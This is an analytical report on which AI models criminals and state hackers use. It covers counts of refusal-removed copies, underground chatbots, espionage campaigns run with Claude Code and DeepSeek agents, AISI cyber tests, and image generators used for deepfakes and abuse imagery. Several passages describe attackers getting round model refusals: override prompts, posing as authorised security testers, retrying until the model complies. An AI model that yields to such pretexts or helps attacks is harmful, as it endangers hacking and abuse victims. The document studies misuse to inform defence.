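Counting copies altered to remove safety training may miss the misuse of models that already comply with harmful requests, because malicious users don't need to alter them. People often use these counts to judge which models attract misuse because altered copies are easy to find on model hubs.

Suppose two models have 1,000 malicious users each. The strict model refuses something that 900 of its users need, so those 900 switch to altered copies. The permissive model refuses something that only 200 of its users need.

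| | Strict release | Permissive release |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use an altered copy | 900 | 200 |
| Use the original release | 100 | 800 |

The two models attract the same amount of misuse, but counting only altered copies would make the strict model appear to attract four and a half times as much. Dividing the number of malicious users of altered copies by the share of malicious users who need one would correct this, giving 1,000 for each model, but nobody knows that share. Errors in estimating it matter most for permissive models. If researchers took the share to be 10 percent instead of 20 for the permissive model, they would estimate 2,000 malicious users. If they took it to be 80 percent instead of 90 for the strict model, they would estimate 1,125.

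Sokhansanj's and 10a Labs' counts come from searches for altered models, which would not normally turn up a permissive original release. Lin and colleagues' broader count largely avoids this problem.

The size of the error also depends on the crime. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the longer hacking tasks, so a fraudster who bluntly asks for a phishing message may need an altered copy when a hacker does not. Only 4 percent of the models in Lin and colleagues' study advertise offensive cybersecurity, perhaps because few people want a model for hacking, or because ordinary releases already do much of what hackers ask.

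Lawful demand creates an error in the other direction. Novelists and role-players also look for altered copies when a strict model refuses them, so more altered copies may appear after a developer tightens its refusals, even if misuse hasn't risen. Both errors make strict models look worse than permissive ones. A developer whose model has few altered copies therefore can't conclude that malicious users have avoided it, because they may be using the model as released.

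## Which models criminals and state hackers have been found using

Investigators have sometimes identified the model behind a criminal chatbot, a piece of malware or a break-in. These cases are the most direct evidence of what malicious users choose, but they are far from a random sample. In most of the serious attacks, the attackers used closed models or what appear to be ordinary open-weight releases. Models modified to remove refusals appear mainly in sexual role-play services and in chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals.

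### The first criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on underground forums began offering chatbots that would write malware and phishing emails. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 such products from that year. Fourteen were commercial services, found among 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by giving an existing model their own instructions.

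The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, mostly by buying them. Two were little more than jailbreak prompts, but the other seven each ran on a particular model. Two of those seven came as source code that named the model, and one ran on a website that displayed it. For a fourth, the researchers identified the model from the data passing between the service and their browser.

The last three cases offered only hints about which model was used, so the researchers sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, collected about 15,000 replies, and trained a program to recognise each model by its writing and code. In tests, the program was right about 87 percent of the time. It had to pick one of the six even if the real model was something else, but in all three cases its pick matched the hints.

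| Model | Commercial services | Hosted projects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI's older Davinci models | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 0 | 6 |
| Two versions of Anthropic's Claude | 0 | 16 |
| Altered versions of Meta's Llama | 1 | 2 |

Of the 198 hosted projects, 196 used closed models, but this partly reflects what the two websites offered. Six of the seven commercial services used OpenAI's models, which is better evidence of preference because their sellers had a freer choice.

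The sellers still cared about refusals. Three of those six services used the Davinci models, which the study classes as uncensored, and two of the three contained no jailbreak prompt. In 2023, a seller could rent a permissive model from OpenAI and did not need to download one. The study's term "uncensored" therefore does not mean open-weight.

The service built on an altered Llama 2 rarely refused, but its code was poor. About 90 percent of its replies to requests for malicious code were in the expected format, but only 21 percent contained code that would compile. For one service that jailbroke GPT-3.5, the figures were 78 and 67 percent. For another GPT-3.5 service they were only 14 and 5 percent, so using a closed model did not guarantee good code either. Code that compiles may also fail to work. The researchers tested the services' attacks on two known software flaws, and none worked.

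On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired the Davinci models for all its customers, and the three services that relied on them stopped working. OpenAI did not have to know about the services to cut them off. The service running on an altered Llama 2 was still available in March. A seller who worries about suddenly losing a product therefore has a reason to use an open-weight model, even a weaker one.

WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of the period, took in about $28,000 in under two months, but it is weak evidence of which models criminals used. Its seller claimed to use an open-weight model from EleutherAI, but the researchers couldn't test this because they paid for access and never received it. Other buyers also complained that they paid and got no access.

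It is also unclear how much harm any of these products did. Lin and colleagues compared the phishing material they had generated with 71 real phishing emails and about 36,000 real phishing pages, and found no match. Different requests would have produced different text, so this doesn't show that criminals never used the services. The study is much better evidence of what sellers offered than of what reached victims.

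### Services that advertise a lack of limits

By 2025 many more altered models were available, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined the commercial use of some of them. The researchers began with 853 web applications that directories listed as uncensored. They kept 188 after checking what each one offered, and identified the models behind 65 of those. Of these 65, 52 used at least one model that was uncensored by the study's broad definition, which also covers some original releases that never had refusals.

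The researchers identified the models from information that the services or their users disclosed. Some services listed their models on a settings page, and users discussed others in chat groups. For 30 of the 52, the researchers found the model's name in the data that the service sent to their browser. A careful operator can hide all of this information, and the 123 applications whose models remain unknown may include those whose operators have the most to hide.

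Most of the 52 services offered a choice of models. Of the 52, 37 (71 percent) also offered closed models or open-weight models with their safeguards intact, such as GPT-4o and an original Llama release. Operators would have little reason to include these if their customers cared only about permissiveness, so some customers presumably want a stronger model for the requests it will answer.

One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users ran two models that had been modified to remove refusals, and renamed them, which concealed their origin. Customers on its more expensive subscriptions, which cost up to $99.99 a month, also got GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. Those subscriptions included extras such as voice calls, so the price difference doesn't measure what customers would pay for the models alone.

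Sexual role-play was the most common purpose, with 37 services, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. In 85 percent of cases, the operator had picked a model whose makers advertised it for that kind of use. Operators therefore seem to look for a permissive model that suits the job, rather than treating such models as interchangeable. One role-play model appears in 18 of the 52 services.

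The researchers started their search from services that advertise themselves as uncensored, so their results can't establish how many malicious services run only on closed models. The advertising is also unreliable, since 13 of the 65 services whose models they identified apparently used no uncensored open-weight model.

The researchers also searched three crime forums for the names of uncensored models. They collected 16,106 listings and, after filtering and reading them, found 32 about such models. Twenty promoted an application, and the other 12 explained how to build one at home instead of paying for a commercial criminal chatbot.

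The 16,106 search results were matches for 1,124 keywords, some of which also occur in posts unrelated to AI. They are not a sample of what forum members discuss, so the 0.2 percent figure is not the share of all forum listings that concern uncensored models. The search also didn't target posts about jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Hughes and colleagues, who read forum posts about AI more generally, found mostly mainstream products.

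### Sellers who claim to have their own model

Sellers have good reason to be vague about their products, since a customer who learned that a $100 subscription was a free model, or a jailbreak prompt for ChatGPT, might stop paying. As described earlier, Google's researchers found at least one supposedly custom criminal AI that ran on commercial models.

Sellers later used the WormGPT name as a brand for chatbots built on different models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that one ran on xAI's closed model Grok and another on Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral. Cato got the chatbots to reveal the hidden instructions their sellers had written to override the models' refusals.

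A more recent service may really use an altered open-weight model. On 24 August 2026, the security company Sophos noticed an advertisement on a hacking forum for a chatbot called Luciferus. The seller claimed it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that it is built on Alibaba's Qwen. When Sophos asked for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, the cheapest version of Luciferus supplied the code, though Sophos did not check whether it worked.

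The seller presents Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic says this is attractive because a jailbreak stops working once the model's developer blocks it, while a seller who controls the model can keep the service running. Subscriptions cost between $35 and $75 a month on the forum and less on the seller's own website. Anyone can download an altered Qwen for free, so customers are paying for convenience, and they give up the privacy of running a model locally.

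### Attackers who used open-weight models without altering them

LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025, is one of the clearest cases of a state using an open-weight model. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug asked a Qwen coding model to write commands for collecting documents and information about the system. It used an unmodified model through Hugging Face's hosting service, so the attackers didn't have to alter the model or run it on their own hardware. System administrators use such commands every day, so the requests were unlikely to trigger a refusal.

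PromptLock, which the security company ESET found a month later, used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write parts of a ransomware attack. ESET initially called it the first AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype. It is evidence that an open-weight model can write parts of an attack, but not that criminals prefer open-weight models.

Most of the 2026 cases involve open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In July, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. The hacker sent orders through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent looked for targets, found published attack tools and launched attacks.

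*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent's own attempts failed, and that the hacker got further by working manually but never took full control of an intended target. The hacker had also set up four other Chinese model families and had made only light use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 thinks this looks like someone comparing the products on the market.

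It isn't clear why DeepSeek won that comparison, but refusals, price and geography are all possible reasons. The hacker lived in southern China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service, and some of the recorded use of Claude Code was to test a proxy connection. For this person, closed American models had a higher *k* (the money and effort needed to get and run a model), regardless of what they refused.

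Geography may affect Chinese state hackers in the same way. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, but said DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and users can customise them. Customising might include removing refusals, or just adapting the model to a particular job.

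The largest documented campaign of this kind began in October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for security testing. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. These are CrowdStrike's findings, and no government or victim had confirmed them by early November.

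An attacker who used a DeepSeek model did not necessarily run it privately, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own service. CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests that the group may have paid for access to both models. If so, the group gave up what Saxe sees as the main advantage of open weights, that nobody else can watch how the model is used.

Reports of attacks with "open-source AI" need similar care because an open-source agent can use a closed model. In August 2026 the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source agents against Taiwan's government, as Axios reported, but that finding alone doesn't identify the model the agents used.

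Forum discussions offer some evidence of how less prominent hackers use new open-weight models. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's publication, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. They were using prompts to get around the original release's refusals instead of waiting for an altered copy. The tests described earlier suggest that GLM-5.2 seldom refuses hacking tasks that come with a harmless explanation. Baker added that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen in real attacks wasn't very good.

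### Attackers who used closed models

In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). With an open-weight model, the group could have avoided refusals, monitoring and dependence on a service not offered in China, so it presumably thought Claude's ability outweighed these drawbacks. The best open-weight models lagged further behind Claude at the time, so there would have been more reason to accept the drawbacks than there is now.

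Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four groups active between May and August 2026. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. The Spanish- and English-speaking group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations.

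All four groups got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. This helps explain why they did not need models with their refusals removed.

Skill seems to have made less difference than one might expect. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups were less technically accomplished than the other two, but they used the same kinds of model and still compromised several targets. Writers on open-weight models often expect people with little skill to rely on ready-made uncensored copies instead. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

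Stolen access makes closed models even more attractive. Criminals sell one another jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 instead of buying these prompts and keys. This is a reasonable forecast, but it is not evidence that attackers have done so.

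### Why known cases overstate the use of closed models

The method by which investigators learn of a case affects which models they find.

| How the model came to light | Examples | What this method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A provider noticed misuse of its own service | The Claude Code espionage campaign | Models that run elsewhere |
| Attackers left their own server open | CrowdStrike's four groups, Unit 42's lone hacker, the ARTEX campaign | Careful attackers |
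| Malware contained the model's name | LameHug, PromptLock | Attacks planned or written with AI beforehand |
| Researchers bought or tested a service | The 2023 chatbots, Luciferus | People who run a model for themselves |

None of these methods would normally reveal a fraudster who writes messages using a model running on a laptop with its refusals removed, because nothing in the messages identifies the model.

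Misuse of closed models is easier to discover, so they can account for more of the known attacks even if attackers use privately run models more often. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators know of 20 attacks with closed models and five with privately run ones. If they discover one in ten of the first kind and one in a hundred of the second, the true numbers are 200 and 500. When closed models have four times as many known cases, they are used in more attacks only if their misuse is less than four times as likely to be discovered as misuse of privately run models, and nobody has measured that ratio.

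The chance of identifying the model behind an attack probably differs between crimes. An agent that attacks hundreds of networks needs a server, communicates constantly and leaves files behind, so investigators have a fair chance of finding out which model it ran on. Text is much harder to trace to a model. The evidence that attackers favour Claude and DeepSeek is therefore strongest for ambitious hacking and weakest for fraud, harassment and propaganda, where a small permissive model is often good enough.

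Cases where attackers exposed their own servers are the most useful for comparing closed and open-weight models, because their discovery didn't depend on a provider. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself opened a file server that anyone could read, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. CrowdStrike found its four groups through infrastructure they had left open on the web, and it recovered the ARTEX agents' records from an intermittently exposed controller.

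These six operations used mainly Claude and DeepSeek models. If most serious hackers had switched to models with their refusals removed, such models would probably appear more often in operations exposed by the attackers' mistakes. But six is a small sample, and it may still be skewed, because someone who runs a private model for secrecy is probably also more careful about securing a server.

Scans of exposed model servers can show which models are running, but not necessarily what they're used for. SentinelLABS found mostly ordinary model families on the 175,000 open Ollama machines described earlier, but it generally couldn't connect a machine to a crime. Investigators can usually see either the attack or the private model, but seldom both.

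Some errors also understate closed models' share. Providers miss attackers who pose as security testers, and if a provider publishes no reports on misuse, its customers' attacks are left out of the record. When sellers pass off a jailbroken commercial model as their own, open-weight or custom models look more common than they are. These errors are probably smaller than the undercount of local use, which is almost invisible, but no one can be sure.

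### How the ability gap and running costs change the choice

The choice between closed and open-weight models also depends on how much ability an attacker gives up, and how much money they save, with an open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, which is the source of the four-to-seven-month gap mentioned earlier.

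AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that tested particular hacking skills, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The longer tests used simulated company networks. In one, a model has to carry out 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a closed model that was not among the leaders even when it was released. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had only a few of these networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble following a long plan.

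The larger gap on long tasks fits what attackers have been doing. Someone who wants a model to run a whole intrusion has more to gain from a closed one than someone who needs help with a single step. But AISI's networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so its results can't show how well either kind of model would do against a well-protected target.

The differences in cost were much larger. AISI compared the developers' advertised prices for a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network, and for single tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

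| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Network run, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 |
| Network run, Claude Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 |
| Single task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Single task, Claude Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

One such run against each of 200 targets, about as many as in the ARTEX campaign, would cost $17,000 at $85 per run or $238 at $1.19 per run. The difference would hardly matter to a state, but it might matter to a criminal with little money.

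Which model is more profitable depends on how much a successful attack brings in. Suppose a closed model costs $85 per victim and succeeds half the time, while an open-weight model costs $1.19 and succeeds one time in 20 (the success rates are invented). If a success brings in $100, an attacker loses an average of $35 per attempt with the closed model and makes about $4 with the open-weight one. If it brings in $10,000, the attacker averages about $4,900 with the closed model and $500 with the open-weight one. The closed model is more profitable once a success brings in more than about $186.

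Attackers with many low-value targets should therefore be the first to turn to open-weight models, which are cheap to run, while those with a few valuable targets have more reason to pay for a more capable model. Stolen accounts disrupt this pattern by giving attackers access to closed models for little or no money, which may be one reason closed models remain common despite their price.

Cheap access also isn't necessarily private. AISI's figures are prices for using a model through its developer's service, where the developer can see requests. They don't include the cost of the machines an attacker would need to run a large model privately.

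Refusals by the open-weight models hardly affected AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, and AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

It is uncertain whether the gap will keep closing. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026), but it still trailed the leading models.

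## Whether users of image generators stay with less filtered versions

Cases of language-model misuse seldom show which models an attacker rejected, or why. Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, offer a better comparison. Two versions of the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion came out about a month apart in late 2022, and anyone could download either one. The developer of the later version had filtered sexual images out of its training data. If people who make sexual images care mostly about how permissive a model is, one would expect them to have stayed with the earlier version.

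### What changed in Stable Diffusion 2.0

The first photorealistic generator of 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was a closed model with filters on its training data, prompts and output. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights and a separate program to block explicit pictures, which users could easily switch off. Runway ML released version 1.5 in October. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power for it, released version 2.0 in November.

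Both versions were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web. For 2.0, Stability AI used a detector to score how likely each image was to be unsafe, and dropped images that scored above a threshold. Microsoft's page for the closely related version 2.1 lists the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A threshold that low probably also removed many harmless pictures of people.

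Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images. A model that can make both may be able to combine them.

The new version also had a different text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. Users found they could no longer imitate a particular artist by adding the artist's name. According to The Decoder, Stability AI had not selectively removed artists from the data, though many users assumed it had. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* adds that people had to relearn how to write prompts.

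Kamachee and colleagues found one forum post that called Stable Diffusion 2.0 poor for "celebrities, artists, and NSFW content" and another that said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. These posts show that the filter annoyed some users, but not how many left because of it.

### How few people adapted version 2

The best adoption data come from Civitai, a hub for image generators where people publish adaptations of the original releases. Most adaptations are add-ons, small files that teach a model a style, an object or a person's face. The rest are complete altered models. Kamachee and colleagues counted the adaptations tagged as adult and reported the ratio of these to ordinary ones. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

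| | Versions 1.x | Versions 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Adult adaptations | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Adult adaptations per ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary adaptations (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

Images on the site show the same pattern. Searches for three explicit terms returned 128 results for versions 2.x, at least 179,000 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL, a later and larger model from Stability AI. The totals count an image once for each term it matches, but this could not produce a difference of more than a thousandfold.

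Adult adaptations are about 200 times scarcer for 2.x than for 1.x, but ordinary adaptations are about 80 times scarcer too, so the 200-fold gap alone is not strong evidence that users avoided the filter. If 2.x had the same ratio of adult to ordinary adaptations as 1.x, it would have about 460 adult ones instead of 186. The part of the gap specific to adult content is therefore a factor of about two and a half.

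That factor may understate the filter's effect, because the filter could have driven away ordinary users too. Someone who makes mostly harmless pictures may still prefer a model that can draw nudes, and people who publish add-ons want to reach the largest audience. So the filter could account for anywhere between a factor of two and a half and nearly the whole gap. Narrowing that range requires looking at what else might have driven users away.

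### Other reasons to stay with version 1.5

**Image quality.** Stability AI claimed that Stable Diffusion 2.0 "greatly improves" the pictures, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Some users disagreed, including one quoted by Creative Bloq who argued that a better design couldn't make up for good images missing from the training data. If the strict filter made the model worse at drawing people in general, poor quality is one of the ways the filter put users off rather than a rival explanation.

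The new encoder was worse at imitating artists' styles, which gave ordinary users a reason to leave that was unrelated to sexual content. This may explain a good part of the 80-fold gap. It doesn't explain as well why adult adaptations were so scarce even among the few made for version 2, because photorealistic images don't depend on a painter's style. However, the new version's weakness with celebrities would have mattered to anyone making fake pictures of them.

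An add-on made for one version of an image generator generally doesn't work with another, so a user who switches may lose the use of a whole collection. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 231,252 models on Civitai and lists the 30 most downloaded add-ons. At least 22 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none was listed as made for 2.x. Many were general tools, such as ones that add detail or correct badly drawn hands, so even users with no interest in sexual images had reason to stay with 1.5.

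But Civitai opened in November 2022, the same month Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, so users had few add-ons to lose at first. The growing collection of add-ons for 1.5 is a better explanation for why version 2 never recovered than for why people initially rejected it. Total download counts also favour older add-ons, which have had more time to accumulate downloads.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 could make larger pictures, which takes more memory. But SDXL needs more memory than either earlier version, and people still made tens of thousands of adaptations for it, so hardware can't have been decisive for most of them.

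SDXL also tests the add-on explanation, because its users had to start a new collection of add-ons and did so anyway. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images by then, which would make SDXL strong evidence that filtering mattered rather than add-ons. However, the company's technical report doesn't describe how it treated such images. The researchers base their view partly on the rise in adult use, so that rise isn't independent proof that relaxing the filter caused it. SDXL also made better pictures, which would have attracted users whatever its training data contained.

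Filtering remains the most likely reason for the low share of adult adaptations. It probably also contributed to the wider rejection, but how much is unknown because Stability AI changed the encoder and the data at the same time.

### Which models offenders used

Most adult content on a hub involves no real person, and much of it is lawful. There is less evidence on abuse, and most of it comes from child-protection bodies.

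In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn reported that offenders were using open-source image models to produce child sexual abuse material (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*). That December, the observatory's Thiel found such material in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

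Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders by late 2024. They mostly used derivatives that hobbyists had trained further on adult material, rather than the original release. The most committed malicious users had therefore stayed with the less filtered line two years after 2.0 came out. Thorn doesn't give the share of images that came from each model, so we can't tell from its ranking how large the lead was.

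Photorealistic AI-generated images made up about one percent of all abuse files in the offender communities Thorn sampled, and that share stayed fairly stable between its two analyses. The proportion of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from 66 to 82.8 percent.

Thorn doubts that cleaner training data alone would have made much difference. Hobbyists made the derivatives that offenders preferred, and they could have added sexual images to a filtered model too. Some users expected this when 2.0 appeared. It hardly happened, as the 186 adult adaptations show, but this doesn't refute Thorn, because hobbyists who already had 1.5 had little reason to spend time modifying 2.0. The comparison only shows what people do when a less filtered version of similar quality is available.

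The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, has the longest series of counts. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14 percent from about 7,000 in 2024. The total includes only items that analysts found and assessed, so it depends on how hard they looked as well as on how much exists. It also doesn't show which models were used.

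Kamachee and colleagues note that the foundation also reported a 26,362 percent rise in photorealistic AI videos of abuse. The percentage is so large because there were very few such videos the year before, at most about 30 if the 8,029 items include all of the 2025 videos. Still, the rise shows that some offenders had moved beyond version 1.5, which makes still images, once newer models could produce convincing video.

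### Models made to imitate real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the largest study of downloadable deepfake models. It has three parts, and the researchers generated no images themselves.

The researchers first collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which imitated an identifiable person. These 34,439 models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. As with language models, a few accounts uploaded many of the models. One account uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders published only one.

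Next they compared Stable Diffusion with Flux, a newer open-weight generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with either name in the title, left out rarely downloaded models and plain copies, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They found that 29 percent of the Flux models imitated a real person, compared with 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion models. Across both groups, 96 percent of the models that imitated a real person imitated a woman.

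Finally, the researchers read the hubs' rules and the models' descriptions. Few descriptions openly offered sexual images of real people, but many hinted at them. The researchers suspect that uploaders disguised the models' purpose to stay within the rules. Civitai has since banned models of real people.

The study is better evidence that Flux attracted deepfake makers quickly than that it had overtaken Stable Diffusion. A search by title found that deepfake models for Flux had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai within five months of its release, nearly as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion over two years. Uploads of celebrity models also jumped in the month Flux came out. But the models found by title had only 1.5 million downloads in total, about a tenth of the 14.9 million for models with the celebrity tag. Most of the missing downloads probably belong to Stable Diffusion, which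 had a head start of nearly two years.

Hub data don't cover the people who make deepfakes for others. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads from an anonymous forum between late January and early March 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. More than half depicted people who were not public figures, whom counts of celebrity models would largely miss.

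The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which generator had made each image. Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, accounted for 42 percent of the images and Flux for 15 percent. The figures exclude partly altered photographs because the detector can't reliably identify the model behind those. They report no test of how often the detector identifies the right generator, so small differences between models mean little.

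Among the 4,216 adapted models that forum users shared links to, SDXL was the most common base, followed by Flux, so by 2026 many people who made sexual deepfakes had left version 1.5 for newer models. They had stayed with 1.5 when the alternative was 2.0, but switched despite its permissiveness once there were better models they could adapt to the same purpose.

SDXL was about twice as common among images of celebrities (36 percent) as among images of other people (18 percent). Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many ready-made add-ons that imitate celebrities. Here too, what others have already built seems to influence the choice of model.

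Most people on the forum didn't choose a model. They posted a request, and someone with the skill and equipment fulfilled it. One producer made 780 of the deepfakes, about 3 percent. A few producers can therefore determine which models appear in a count like this, even if the people requesting the images have no preference.

### A filtered model that people adapted anyway

Another result in the forum study seems to contradict the history of version 2. About two-thirds of the videos came from a single open-weight video model, although its developer says it filtered inappropriate material from all of the training data.

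The filter may have been weak. Kamachee and colleagues found only one sentence about it in the developer's technical report, and the developer didn't reply to their questions. Or the filter may have worked, and people later trained the model on sexual material. Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that adapt video generators, many of them for adult content.

The second explanation, if right, would account for both cases. Users rejected Stable Diffusion 2.0 when they already had an unfiltered model that was about as good. The filtered video model may have been good enough to be worth adapting. In the earlier formula, even a small removal effort *R* decides the choice when two models score almost the same, but it matters much less when one is clearly better. The evidence can't confirm this explanation because nobody outside the company knows what the developer filtered out.

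### People who use whatever is in front of them

Someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake no longer needs to download a model, because Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small applications that let users run a model from their browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated Spaces in June and July 2026 for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

Researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then tested nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated photograph of a woman. Seven undressed her in response to one plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan,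 2026) says that mainstream closed services such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests.

The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, 73 percent of which a language model classified as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 650) asked for the person in the picture to be undressed or otherwise sexualised, and 6.7 percent (about 50) concerned a minor.

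It is doubtful that the 73 percent is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. They removed identical requests, but a user who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and someone who wanted a background removed was probably quicker to go elsewhere. They deliberately kept no data that would identify users, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. It is also unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real. The experiment does show that sexual requests were common on an ordinary-looking tool, and that the people who made them hadn't sought out a model labelled uncensored.

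A closed model can attract the same demand if it is permissive enough. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok to sexualise photographs of others on a large scale. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak. Cui and colleagues cite another of about 3 million over 11 days, an average of more than 11,000 an hour. An average can't exceed a peak, so the two estimates must be based on different definitions or methods.

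By either estimate, Grok produced about as many images in two or three hours as Cui and colleagues found on the forum in six weeks. Many of the Grok images were probably less explicit, and the forum count covers only what people posted. Even so, the difference suggests that a permissive tool built into a popular service can lead to far more abuse than models that users have to find and run themselves. Permissiveness clearly mattered, but so did convenience, and the abuse didn't require open weights.

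### What carries over to language models

The Stable Diffusion case is more about removing knowledge than about refusals. Version 1.5 was not trained to refuse requests, and version 2.0 differed in what it had learned to draw. In the formula, Stability AI lowered *q*, the chance that the model can do the task, and left *a*, the chance that it complies, roughly unchanged. The case therefore supports the idea that data filtering can lead users to choose other models, but it is weak evidence about refusal training.

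Several differences make it hard to apply even that lesson directly:

- Version 1.5 has only about a billion parameters, so it runs on an ordinary home computer. People can adapt such a model with a modest set of pictures. A language model capable of running a long intrusion is hundreds of times larger and much harder to adapt.
- Nudity is a fairly narrow visual subject, so a developer can filter it out and a hobbyist can put it back. The harmful knowledge in a language model tends to be harder to separate, as with hacking, or harder to restore, as with some weapons.
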